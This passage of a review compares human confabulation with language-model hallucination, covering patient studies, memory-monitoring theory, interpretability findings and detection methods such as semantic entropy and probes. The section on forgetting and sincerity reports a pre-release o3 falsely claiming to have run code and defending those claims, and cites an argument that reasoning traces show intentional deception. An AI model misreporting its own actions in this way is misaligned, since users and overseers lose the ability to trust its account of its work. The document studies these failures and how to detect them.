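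Liverani and colleagues tested whether pleasant material affects the reality filter. Their volunteers were slightly slower and less accurate with pleasant pictures than with neutral ones, but the filter's electrical signal was equally strong for both. This is evidence that pleasantness doesn't weaken a healthy filter. We can infer less from it about Fotopoulou's patients, because wishes could still influence which ideas come to mind once the filter has failed.

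#### Executive failure

Executive functions, such as planning and switching between tasks, also depend heavily on the frontal lobes. In some patients they recover around the time confabulation stops, which led several researchers to suggest that confabulation results from amnesia combined with poor executive control. But Schnider's patients who acted on their confabulations did no worse on executive tests than equally amnesic patients who didn't confabulate. Dalla Barba and La Corte conclude that executive failure is neither necessary nor sufficient for confabulation. Standard tests might still miss the kind of control that recall requires.

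#### Filling gaps

The oldest explanation of confabulation is that patients make things up to hide gaps in their memory. Researchers test it with questions that almost nobody can answer. Dalla Barba's interview includes questions about what the patient did on 13 March 1985, who won the World Cup in 1977 (no World Cup was held that year), and what the meaningless word "adikapo" means. If patients filled every gap, they would invent answers to these too, but in most studies they say "I don't know", as healthy people do. Dalla Barba and La Corte say this disproves the theory, and the review *Confabulations (II)* calls such models outdated.

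Some patients are exceptions. M.L. answered impossible questions when healthy people said they didn't know. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes another patient, C, who confabulated more than usual on questions like the one about 13 March 1985. Dalla Barba himself has published a case of this kind, under the name "confabulatory hypermnesia".

The test is also stronger evidence against the idea that patients fill every gap in their memory than against the idea that they confabulate to avoid embarrassment. Nobody is embarrassed at having forgotten an ordinary day decades ago, so a patient who confabulated only to avoid embarrassment would say "I don't know" when asked about that day, but would still invent last night's dinner. Schnider thinks gap-filling explains some momentary confabulations, though he found no link between it and the confabulations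 that patients act on.

### How healthy people decide whether to answer

People with undamaged brains also have to decide which of their memories to report. Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith separated this decision from memory itself in a 1996 paper, *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*. In their model, a person retrieves a candidate answer, estimates how likely it is to be right (monitoring), and gives it only if the estimate meets a threshold (control). The threshold depends on the situation. A witness under oath should set it higher than someone telling a story to friends.

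To test the model, they asked people general-knowledge questions under two sets of rules. Under forced report, participants had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate their confidence. Under free report, they could leave questions unanswered, and they earned money for right answers and lost it for wrong ones. Participants' answers were considerably more accurate under free report, because they withheld many that would have been wrong. With a heavier penalty for wrong answers, they gave fewer answers, and a higher proportion were right. However, they also withheld some right answers. Participants' confidence in an answer predicted almost perfectly whether they chose to give it.

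Being free to withhold answers improves people's accuracy more when they monitor their own memory well. Suppose two people would each get 50 of 100 questions right, and each withholds 40 answers under free report. If 35 of the first person's withheld answers are wrong, 45 of the remaining 60 are right, an accuracy of 75%. If the second person can't tell right answers from wrong ones and withholds 40 at random, accuracy stays at about 50%. Koriat and Goldsmith found something similar with deceptive questions, which many people confidently get wrong, and on which the option to withhold answers helped much less.

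The model also shows why a count of confabulations is hard to interpret. A patient may confabulate because memory supplies worse candidates, because monitoring rates bad candidates too highly, or because the threshold is too low. Neither forced answers nor free answers alone can show which, so a test needs both, or at least a count of the questions the person left unanswered.

### Inventing details and later believing them

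Healthy people can come to believe details they knowingly invented. In 1998, Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza showed children and college students a film clip and then asked about things that never appeared in it. They told some participants to answer every question, even if they had to guess. A week later, participants of all ages remembered seeing some of the details they had made up, and the youngest children did so most often.

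In *Interviewing Witnesses*, Zaragoza and other colleagues then tested the effect of feedback. Adults watched a video and then had to invent answers in a face-to-face interview. The interviewer told them that some of these answers were correct and gave only a neutral "O.K." to others. A week later, participants had false memories of events they had knowingly made up. Being told that an answer was correct made false memories more common and increased people's confidence in them.

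These experiments mostly involved small details. In 2008, Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza made participants invent whole events, with people, places and actions that the film hadn't shown. Most resisted strongly, and few had false memories of the events when tested a week later. But after eight weeks, when participants described the film in their own words, they reported the invented events as real nearly half the time. Some had correctly rejected the same events in the first test.

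Source monitoring explains this delay well. Soon after the interview, people remember both the invented event and the effort of inventing it. As the memory of that effort fades, the event may still be familiar and detailed enough for them to mistake it for something they saw. The participants had no brain damage and knew at first that they were guessing, so people can become confident in a claim they invented just because they have forgotten where it came from.

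The comparison with patients is limited because an interviewer pressed these participants for answers they didn't want to give, while many patients confabulate without pressure and believe what they say from the start.

### A trial of treatment

If confabulation is a failure of checking, training patients to check might help. In *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017) knew of only two earlier attempts, each with a single patient. One had 51 sessions of training to notice his own swearing, on the theory that better self-monitoring would also reduce his confabulations, which it did. The other had 76 sessions in which therapists compared the confabulations in his diary with reality.

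Triviño and colleagues designed a shorter treatment and tested it on 20 patients who had confabulated for at least three months without improving. Ten received nine sessions over three weeks, and ten went on a waiting list. In each session, patients studied 12 items, such as pictures, news stories and facts about their own lives, then recalled them immediately and again after ten minutes. They also said where each memory had come from, such as whether they had seen, heard or imagined an object. The therapist then corrected every error, showed them the original items as proof, and told them it was better not to answer than to guess.

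The researchers measured the results in separate sessions without feedback, before and after the three weeks. The table gives the average number of responses per patient.

| | Treated: before → after | Waiting list: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 → 8.1 | 29.9 → 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 → 42.6 | 20.9 → 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 → 22.3 | 29.5 → 19.2 |
| Wrong sources | 25.1 → 12.2 | 25.7 → 30.2 |

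Confabulations fell by almost three quarters in the treated group. Five patients on the waiting list later had the treatment, and their average fell to 11.0. Relatives reported fewer arguments and less need for supervision at home.

The treated patients replaced false answers with true ones. They also left slightly fewer questions unanswered, so they must have done more than raise their threshold for answering, in Koriat and Goldsmith's terms. The waiting-list patients answered more questions too, but nearly all of the increase was in confabulations. Similarly, some language models answer more questions at higher reasoning effort without knowing more.

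Triviño and colleagues think the patients' later, deliberate checking was intact and the fault was in an early stage of retrieval, possibly in selective attention. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that patients learned more and had more true memories to report because they were told during training to pay closer attention to the items. Because the treatment targeted attention, search and verification together, the trial can't show which of them made the difference.

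The improvement was very large for such a small trial, but the design leaves room for doubt. The researchers didn't assign patients at random. They first assigned patients to the two groups alternately, and later put those from the city of Granada on the waiting list and those from elsewhere in the treatment group. The therapist knew who was in which group. The waiting-list patients had no comparable sessions, so the benefit could have come from practice at memorizing or from regular attention rather than the corrections. The evidence that the effect lasts comes from five patients. Three averaged 14.7 confabulations after three months, one had none after nine months, and one had six after 18 months.

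## Where the psychological theories fit language models and where they fail

Together, the monitoring theories divide remembering into four steps. Language models have fairly close counterparts for producing candidate answers and deciding whether to answer. The match is weaker for checking the candidates, and weakest for keeping track of sources.

| Step | In people | Closest counterpart in a language model |
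|---|---|---|
| Producing a candidate | A cue brings up whatever fits it best | The model predicts a likely continuation |
| Marking its source | Vividness and context suggest whether an event was real | Labels separate the user's text from the model's, but no label separates recalled claims from guesses |
| Checking it | A quick feeling of rightness, then deliberate verification | Internal signals of familiarity, then corrections written in the trace |
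| Deciding to report it | A confidence threshold that depends on the situation | A tendency to answer or decline, which post-training largely sets |

### Familiarity as a check

When Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". It had no information about Batkin, but the name of a sport was the most likely continuation. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologized and named no sport. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the mechanism behind this difference. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They tested their conclusions by strengthening or weakening those features in the original model.

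In chats, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and pushes the model to decline. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan's, activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow the model to answer. When the team artificially activated the known-entity features for the unfamiliar name Batkin, the model named a sport, seemingly at random. When they suppressed "known answer" features for Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical". Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features that detect whether a model recognizes a person or thing.

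This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous one that he didn't write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. The known-entity features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the team suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer about him too.

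The misfire resembles the "feeling of rightness" in the Toronto group's theory, because in both a quick signal lets a false answer through. But the model's signal responds to a name in the question rather than to a particular memory, so it is closer to a sense of knowing the topic. The mistake also loosely fits Dalla Barba's theory, in which patients report a habit instead of a specific event, because the model named a typical paper from Karpathy's field instead of one he wrote.

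The evidence for the mechanism is incomplete. The interventions had to be very strong, and activating the features for unfamiliar names didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism, and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku also answered without reasoning first, so these experiments can't show whether a long trace full of true facts about Karpathy would strengthen the misleading familiarity or expose the gap in the model's knowledge.

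Errors about familiar subjects seem unusually hard to train away. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), models learned to refuse questions on which their wrong answers had little connection to the subject, but they refused only 28% of questions on which the wrong answer drew on real associations with it. Training directly on that second kind of error raised the figure only to 33%.

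### Deciding whether to answer

In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, a model's control can fail even when its monitoring works, so it answers despite internal signs that it lacks the information. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), Polish models wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes, although the models' internal activity clearly distinguished these names from famous ones. Given the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B refused in all five attempts for 24 of 42 invented athletes and 28 of 42 obscure real ones, but for only 7 of 42 famous ones.

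Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, changed Gemma's activations along a single direction associated with familiarity. Shifting them one way raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and shifting them the other way cut refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero. This signal therefore affects whether Gemma refuses, but a model can have a similar signal that rarely affects its answers. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) similarly found that some models often refused to describe people they didn't recognize, while others always produced a confident biography.

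As in people, the threshold can depend on the situation. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a Claude model whose "I don't know" features grew stronger when it played the role of a child, even for a question it could normally answer.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the decision to answer more directly in ten models. Just before a model writes its first word, they compare the score of the likeliest token that would begin an answer with that of the likeliest token that would begin an abstention:

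Δ = score of best answering token − score of best abstaining token

The rule that a model should answer when Δ is zero or more matched what the models did 97.6% of the time. Δ was generally lower for unanswerable questions, but it was still zero or more for 27% of them.

A model computes each token in a series of layers. Components that favored answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that favored abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. A simple classifier based on the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did. Nguyen and colleagues therefore call the problem a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

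That description fits Koriat and Goldsmith's model better than Schnider's, in which the brain filters a memory before the person recognizes it. But the test questions included passages with missing information and questions that have no definite answer, so the result may not apply equally to forgotten facts. The result also concerns the moment before the first word, so it can't show whether a long reasoning trace would strengthen or weaken the tendency to abstain.

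### Telling a guess from a memory

Source monitoring gives the clearest reason to expect longer reasoning to increase confident fabrication. A reasoning trace has no equivalent of the vividness that helps people tell memories from imagination. The token "2005" is the same whether the model recalled the year or guessed it, so when the model rereads the trace, it can't tell from the token which it did.

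As the model continues, however, it can use both the text and the activations it computed while processing earlier text. These activations could preserve some sign of how a claim arose. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that such activations can affect a model's judgment about its own words.

1. The researchers showed Claude a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but forced its reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread".
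2. They asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually answered that it had been an accident.
3. They repeated the test after inserting a pattern representing "bread" into the activations from before the reply. Claude now often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it.

Inserting the same pattern after the reply didn't have a similar effect, so the model was evidently using its earlier activations. The result resembles a source-monitoring error in people, where someone mistakes a vividly imagined event for a real one. But the test concerned whether the model had intended a word, and a model can intend a guess too, so this ability wouldn't necessarily separate guesses from recalled facts. Anthropic also calls such abilities highly unreliable, and found them mainly in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models it tested. *Prefill Awareness in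 Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) later found that Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9–35% of inserted passages that contradicted its usual preferences, with no false alarms.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a human memory test for language models. A model either copied the second word of a pair or made one up, and then had to say whether it had been given the word or had made it up. When asked immediately, all six models correctly identified every word they had made up.

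When the question came only after 10 or 20 pairs, the models correctly identified 38% of their own words and 76% of the words they had received. The gap mostly reflects a bias toward attributing words to someone else. Average accuracy across the two sources was 57%, hardly better than guessing, and only Llama 3.3 70B could clearly tell them apart. People tend to make the same mistake on these word pairs but do considerably better than chance. After the delay, the models' confidence had almost no relation to whether they were right.

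These results may exaggerate the problem. Ranjan and colleagues used the software's default context limit, so some of the earlier words may have dropped out of the model's input before the test. Also, none of the six models was a reasoning model.

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing source monitoring in reasoning traces. They altered half of the traces of four open reasoning models, warned the models about possible alterations, and asked whether each trace had been altered. Accuracy was usually only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, even when the whole trace came from another model. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance.

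The models were also no better at spotting changes to their own traces than to other models' traces. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they located it 42.5–89.5% of the time, depending on the model. They almost never found a paraphrased or missing step. This suggests that they were detecting odd content rather than recognizing their own work. Detecting odd content would help little with a fabricated date, which usually looks as ordinary as a real one. However, the experiment tested whether models could detect someone else's edits. Telling a guess from a recalled fact may be easier or harder.

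### One network for writing and checking

Brain damage can impair a person's ability to check memories while leaving many of those memories intact. In a language model, the same network writes a claim and later checks it. It could repeat its own error, because whatever made it likely to write the claim may also make the claim look right.

Some models also fail to correct errors that they could easily detect elsewhere. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. For example, a model would correct a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but leave the same statement uncorrected in its own reply. The measure of this "blind spot" is:

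blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's text / accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its correction rate drops when an error is its own instead of a user's. A model that corrects 80% of users' errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 non-reasoning models was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could correct their errors but weren't doing so. Tsui traces this to training examples, which rarely show a writer correcting a mistake. By contrast, in two datasets for training reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 words such as "Wait" and "However" in one and 170 in the other.

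Longer reasoning should therefore help models correct mistakes they can recognize, but they fail to recognize many factual errors. When models saw their own naturally occurring errors presented as someone else's work, they caught only 4.3–10.8%. The rest may reflect missing knowledge, which a model can't gain by rechecking its answer.

### Forgetting and sincerity

In Zaragoza's experiments, people came to believe details they had invented, apparently because they forgot inventing them. That explanation doesn't work within a single reasoning trace. When gpt-oss-20b wrote that it was "fairly sure" about 2005, its earlier "maybe" was still in the trace, so if it treated a guess as a memory, it wasn't because the record of guessing was gone.

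Something more like forgetting can happen in training, where models memorize false claims even after retracting them. It can also happen between turns of a conversation. In April 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have taken actions it couldn't take, such as running code, and defended these claims when users questioned them. In one conversation, it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer.

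Transluce suggested that o3 may make false claims partly because its earlier reasoning is removed from its input. When a user asks how o3 reached its last answer, the model no longer has the trace that would show this, so it may make up a plausible account. Henry similarly defended one false claim with another when he said he had adopted his children. But missing reasoning can explain only the later defenses, because the trace was still available when o3 first claimed to have run the code.

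Confabulating patients believe what they say, but it's less clear that models do in any comparable sense. Halstead and Westover told o3-mini to carry out every step of a program for finding prime factors exactly as written. They argue that reasoning traces from difficult requests like this often show intentional deception, which would be hard to tell apart from hallucination by reading only the answer.

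OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to report when it takes shortcuts or breaks instructions. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that, on five tests, this version of GPT-5 hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it admitted about 93% of its hallucinations. It also confessed falsely in 11% of cases, or about a fifth of those in which it hadn't hallucinated. A model that can identify its fabrications afterwards isn't much like Henry, though these results don't show that it recognized them while it was answering.

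### What each theory predicts for longer reasoning

Psychologists developed these theories to explain people, so the predictions in the table are extrapolations.

| Theory | Prediction for longer reasoning | Fit with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Source monitoring | A guess comes to pass for a fact as the model repeats it | Mixed |
| Strategic retrieval | More searching and checking improves recall and removes errors | Good for recall, poor for errors |
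| Reality filter | Little effect, because the check comes before deliberate thought | Poor |
| Gap filling | More reasoning gives the model more chances to fill a gap | Good on some closed-book tests, poor on invented terms |
| Koriat and Goldsmith's model | Wrong answers increase if the model answers more often without monitoring itself better | Good |

The best support for source monitoring comes from Welch and colleagues, who found that answers already written in a trace made token probabilities less informative. Mei and colleagues also found that confidence in answers that stayed wrong rose slightly at higher effort. But considering alternatives while reasoning improved calibration in other models, so rereading a guess doesn't always make it look like a fact.

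Strategic retrieval explains why reasoning helps models recall facts they have stored. When Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the kings of Nepal to find the tenth, the list provided a better cue for recall, much as it might for a person. The theory also implies that further checking should remove false candidates, yet many models gave more wrong answers at higher effort. A model can reject a guess by checking it against memory only if it has stored something that conflicts with that guess.

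Of the psychological theories, the reality filter fits language models worst. Reasoning effort clearly changes whether models answer, which shouldn't happen if an early filter had already decided. The theory also concerns errors involving real but outdated memories, not fabrications.

The gap-filling theory fits language models better than the patients it was supposed to explain. Most patients say "I don't know" to questions that nobody could answer, while gpt-oss-20b often named a place of discovery for invented terms. This is probably because training often rewards models for guessing, whereas no equivalent pressure explains the patients' stories. Some of the latest models, however, decline most questions they can't answer. More reasoning also doesn't always make models fill gaps more often, since gpt-oss-20b invented fewer places at medium reasoning effort than at low.

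Koriat and Goldsmith's model accounts best for the closed-book results. On AA-Omniscience, most language models gave more wrong answers at higher reasoning effort, but the share of attempted answers that were wrong changed little. This pattern is expected if the confidence threshold for answering falls while monitoring stays about the same. But their model doesn't explain why more reasoning should lower the threshold. Source monitoring remains a plausible explanation, since a guess that looks like a fact would pass more easily.

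### "Confabulation" or "hallucination"?

Researchers have argued for years about what to call these errors. The usual objection to "hallucination" is that the word means perceiving something that isn't there, and a language model doesn't perceive anything when it answers a question. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) adds that models have no consciousness or experience, so the word misleads if people take it literally. The paper also reports the case for "confabulation", which implies no intention to deceive.

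In *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) also prefer "confabulation". They think it is more sensitive to people with mental disorders and makes it clearer that no malice is involved. But they acknowledge that both words come from psychiatry and make models sound human. Medical writers have debated whether avoiding the stigma of "hallucination" justifies these drawbacks. The objection about consciousness also applies to "confabulation", which normally implies that someone sincerely believes a false memory.

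Other papers use "confabulation" in narrower technical senses, which differ from one another. *ReFACT* (2025) uses it for fluent, plausible text with subtle factual errors, such as the claim that mitochondria produce glucose. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) compares certain misleading prompts to the questions that provoke confabulation in patients, but doesn't settle which term to use.

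Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, call all confident errors "hallucinations" and sort them by asking the question again in about ten different wordings. If any version gets the right answer, the original error is a "semantic illusion", named after the way people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though it was Noah who took them. If every version gets a confident wrong answer, the error is a confabulation. The distinction is useful because errors that disappear with rewording are much easier to fix. However, a wording that wasn't tried might have worked, so the test can overestimate how many facts a model can't retrieve.

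This definition doesn't match the patients very well. Those with prefrontal damage often still have the right memory but search for it poorly, so a better question might bring it out. Under this definition, many of their confabulations would count as semantic illusions.

Kim and colleagues also cite a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication". Sui and colleagues reject that word because it can suggest malice. But it is more practical than the psychiatric terms, because someone can establish that a model made up a date without first deciding whether the model has memories or beliefs.

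## Signals inside the model that a claim is made up

Checking whether a model made up a date normally requires looking it up, which takes time and a reliable source. Researchers have also tried three checks that need only the model.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | The trace so far | A correction, or none | The model may lack the fact that would expose the error |
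| Comparing samples | Several attempts at one question | A score for how much they disagree | Every attempt may contain the same fabrication |
| Probe | Internal activations as the model writes | A probability that a claim is false | It may fail on material unlike its training data |

### Recovering from an inserted falsehood

Reasoning models often stop, write "Wait" and go back over a step. To test how well this works, von Recum and colleagues took 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine of their open models could solve. They cut each trace that had led to a right answer at five different points and had another model add a fabricated rule. In a problem about two-digit numbers, for instance, the rule was that multiplying any such number by 9 gives 10 less than the number formed by writing a 5 in front of it. The original model then continued the altered trace eight times, and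 the researchers counted it as having recovered if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered on 83–94% of the problems, depending on where the false rule appeared. The other eight recovered on at least 93%. Recovery made the traces 11–66% longer in eight of the nine models and almost five times as long in the other one.

Models usually began to recover by expressing doubt. In ordinary traces, about 15% of sentences questioned the earlier reasoning. This share jumped after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers reworded a correct trace without changing its meaning, the share fell to about 8%, and the models solved fewer problems. Doubting therefore seems to help, although the rewording could also have done harm in other ways. Adding "Wait" after a fabricated statement helped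 by about one percentage point or less on logic problems, probably because most models were already recovering.

These conditions favored rereading because the models had already solved every problem once, and a false rule in mathematics is easier to notice than a false date.

### False claims that survive rereading

In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined factual claims that models made without any such insertion. They asked about the technical documents that define how the internet works, so they could check each claim against a known text. They selected questions that consistently produced wrong answers and followed every claim through the reasoning traces.

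On ordinary questions, these traces contained an average of 52.7 claims, of which 6.7 were false. The model later corrected or rejected 54% of the false claims and kept the rest, about three per trace. A model can therefore fix more than half of its false claims and still get the answer wrong. These figures don't measure how often rereading prevents a wrong answer, because the team chose traces that ended in wrong answers.

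Other questions contained about three planted errors each. In the traces that ended in wrong answers, the model adopted 26% of the planted errors but kept 56% of the false claims it had produced itself. Tsui found a similar blind spot for errors in a model's own text, although the planted errors here may just have been easier to recognize. In some traces, the model noticed a planted error and then invented facts that made it seem true.

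The traces with wrong answers also contained more explicit reflections than those with right answers, averaging 9.3 compared with 4.4. They were only 37% longer, so length doesn't explain the difference. Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection strengthens false claims. But a model may also reflect more because it doesn't know the answer.

In a more informative experiment, the researchers inserted corrections into reasoning traces that had led to wrong answers and let the model continue. The model accepted 72% of the edits, but the false outcome was reversed in only 22.5% of cases. Edits near the start had more influence than later ones.

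In both experiments, models tended to return to the answer they had reached before anyone changed the trace. This looked like skill at spotting falsehoods when that answer was right and like stubbornness when it was wrong. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews work that similarly found that reflection rarely changes a model's first answer. It also cites research that found reflection more useful, so the question isn't settled.

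### Semantic entropy

A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time. Semantic entropy measures this.

1. The model answers the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Software groups the answers by meaning.
3. A formula measures how widely the answers spread across the groups.

If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy in bits is:

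H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Some versions use the model's token probabilities instead of counting answers. The table applies the counting version to ten answers about the year of a fellowship.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All 2005 | 0 bits |
| Nine 2005, one 2011 | 0.47 bits |
| Five 1993, three 2005, two 2011 | 1.49 bits |
| Ten different years | 3.32 bits |

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts. The entropy of these answers is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three answers, so measuring entropy would have flagged the birthdays as unreliable.

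With a reasoning model, each answer needs a new trace, because a finished trace already names an answer.

In the audit of internet documents, semantic entropy was the best of seven detection methods, with an AUROC of 0.85. AUROC here is the chance that a hallucinated response scores higher than a sound one. SelfCheckGPT, which also compares samples, scored 0.71. The other five scored between 0.41 and 0.53, about what random scores would achieve. One of them flagged 92% of the hallucinations, evidently because it flagged nearly everything.

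The main drawback is time. Lu and colleagues used 20 samples and broke the text into separate claims, which could take two hours for a text of about 1,000 tokens, so a developer could hardly do it for every trace.

### When every sample agrees

Semantic entropy measures whether an answer is stable across repeated attempts, so it can't detect a fabrication that the model repeats every time. If gpt-oss-20b gave 2005 as the year of John Mylopoulos's fellowship in all ten attempts, the entropy would be zero, the same as if it had given the correct year, 1993, ten times.

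A common mistake in the training text, a misleadingly familiar name, or a false claim that training rewarded could have this effect.

Lu and colleagues found cases in which false traces had lower semantic entropy than correct ones, because the model kept returning to the same mistaken claim. Semantic entropy was also a poor indicator of fabricated claims in the chemistry experiments by Li, Ren and colleagues.

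Step-by-step reasoning can also weaken other warning signs. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested eight detection methods on four models, with and without instructions to reason. Reasoning generally made answers more accurate, but it made detection worse in 440 of 768 comparisons.

That is only 57%, and the results varied considerably by method. SelfCheckGPT-Prompt, which relies on a model's judgment of whether its samples support an answer, got worse in 68 of 96 comparisons. EigenScore, which measures how much the activations vary between samples, got worse in 48, and a measure based on the model's attention got worse in only 41.

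Disagreement among sampled answers can reveal uncertainty that a model doesn't report when asked. For example, a model gave the wrong title for Walter Matthau's first film, but its reasoning cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. When the researchers sampled more answers, the correct one, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 attempts in one test and 1 of 20 in another.

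### Comparing the reasoning as well as the answers

A model's final answers can agree even when its reasoning traces contradict one another. In *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) give an example in which three of a model's four answers mentioned New York City, but the traces reached it through different steps and included invented claims. Their method, RACE, compares the traces as well as the answers.

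A small language model first condenses each trace to the steps that matter for the answer. RACE then adds up four scores:

- how often other traces contradict the steps in the main one, with more weight on steps that matter more to the answer;
- how widely the final answers vary, using a refined form of semantic entropy called SINdex;
- how poorly the main reasoning predicts the other answers;
- what share of the names and other entities in the main trace disappeared when it was condensed, as a sign of speculation.

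A higher total means the main answer is more likely to be false. Across six reasoning models and four sets of questions, RACE had an AUROC of 0.72–0.91. Ordinary semantic entropy scored only 0.45–0.56 on two of those sets, far below its result in the audit of internet documents. This test used five additional samples instead of 20, and its longer answers may have been harder to group, but the experiments don't show which difference mattered.

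Most of RACE's advantage over semantic entropy came from handling the answers better. SINdex alone, which ignores the reasoning, scored 0.65–0.89. RACE usually beat it by 1–7 percentage points but lost by almost 2 in one case. On the one set of questions where the team tested each part, contradictions between traces were the most useful signal from the reasoning, and the score for speculation added less than half a point.

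Condensing the traces was essential. When Wang and colleagues compared the original traces paragraph by paragraph, the AUROC was only 0.49–0.71, and adding this score to SINdex usually made SINdex worse. Long traces contain so many abandoned ideas that two traces can differ greatly even when both are sound.

RACE is much quicker than the claim-by-claim version of semantic entropy. In a test on one processor, generating a single response took 31 seconds, generating it with the extra samples took 43, and the checks added 3. But RACE scores the answer as a whole, so it doesn't show which claim is false. It can also miss a fabrication that appears in every trace.

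### Training a probe

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trains probes to detect invented names, dates and citations from a model's activations.

1. A model wrote long answers with as many specific details as possible.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date or citation and marked whether it found support.
3. The researchers recorded the model's activations for each token, taken from a layer close to the end of the network.
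4. They adjusted the probe until it gave high scores to tokens in unsupported details and low scores to the rest.

The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *h* is the list of activations for one token, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A total of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and a total of −2 gives 12%. A name or date gets the score of its highest-scoring token, because only part of it may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

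On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, this probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. A more elaborate probe, which also makes small changes to the model, reached 0.90. Both probes work while the model is writing and add almost no computation.

The labels were imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labeling system found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The training also treated details with too little evidence as invented, so the probes may have learned partly to recognize obscure facts.

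Probes trained on long answers also worked on short trivia questions, but those trained on short answers did poorly on long ones. The probes could also detect wrong answers to mathematics problems, even though they were trained only on names and similar details.

A probe trained on one model could even find fabrications in text written by another, which is useful for monitoring one model with another. But the model reading the text never guessed or recalled the claims in it, so at least part of the signal must come from the text itself, perhaps from names that look unfamiliar or don't fit together. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that the model that wrote a claim had any internal record of guessing.

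### Probes on reasoning traces

The probes for names monitored answers from models that don't reason first. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on more than 10,000 long reasoning traces from three small models. One probe scores each sentence as the model finishes it. A second probe uses that score and the activations to estimate whether the reasoning as a whole has gone wrong, since a model may later correct a false sentence.

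| Model | AUROC for single sentences | AUROC for the finished trace |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The DeepSeek model, the only one trained to reason, gave the best results. Its probe classified 93% of sentences correctly, but labeling every sentence true would have been correct 86% of the time, because only 14% of the sentences were false.

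Errors are most important to catch early, before the model builds on them. In traces from Llama, however, the sentence probe flagged only about a third of the false sentences in the first third of a trace, compared with over 80% in the last third. Throughout the trace, about three quarters of the sentences it flagged were false.

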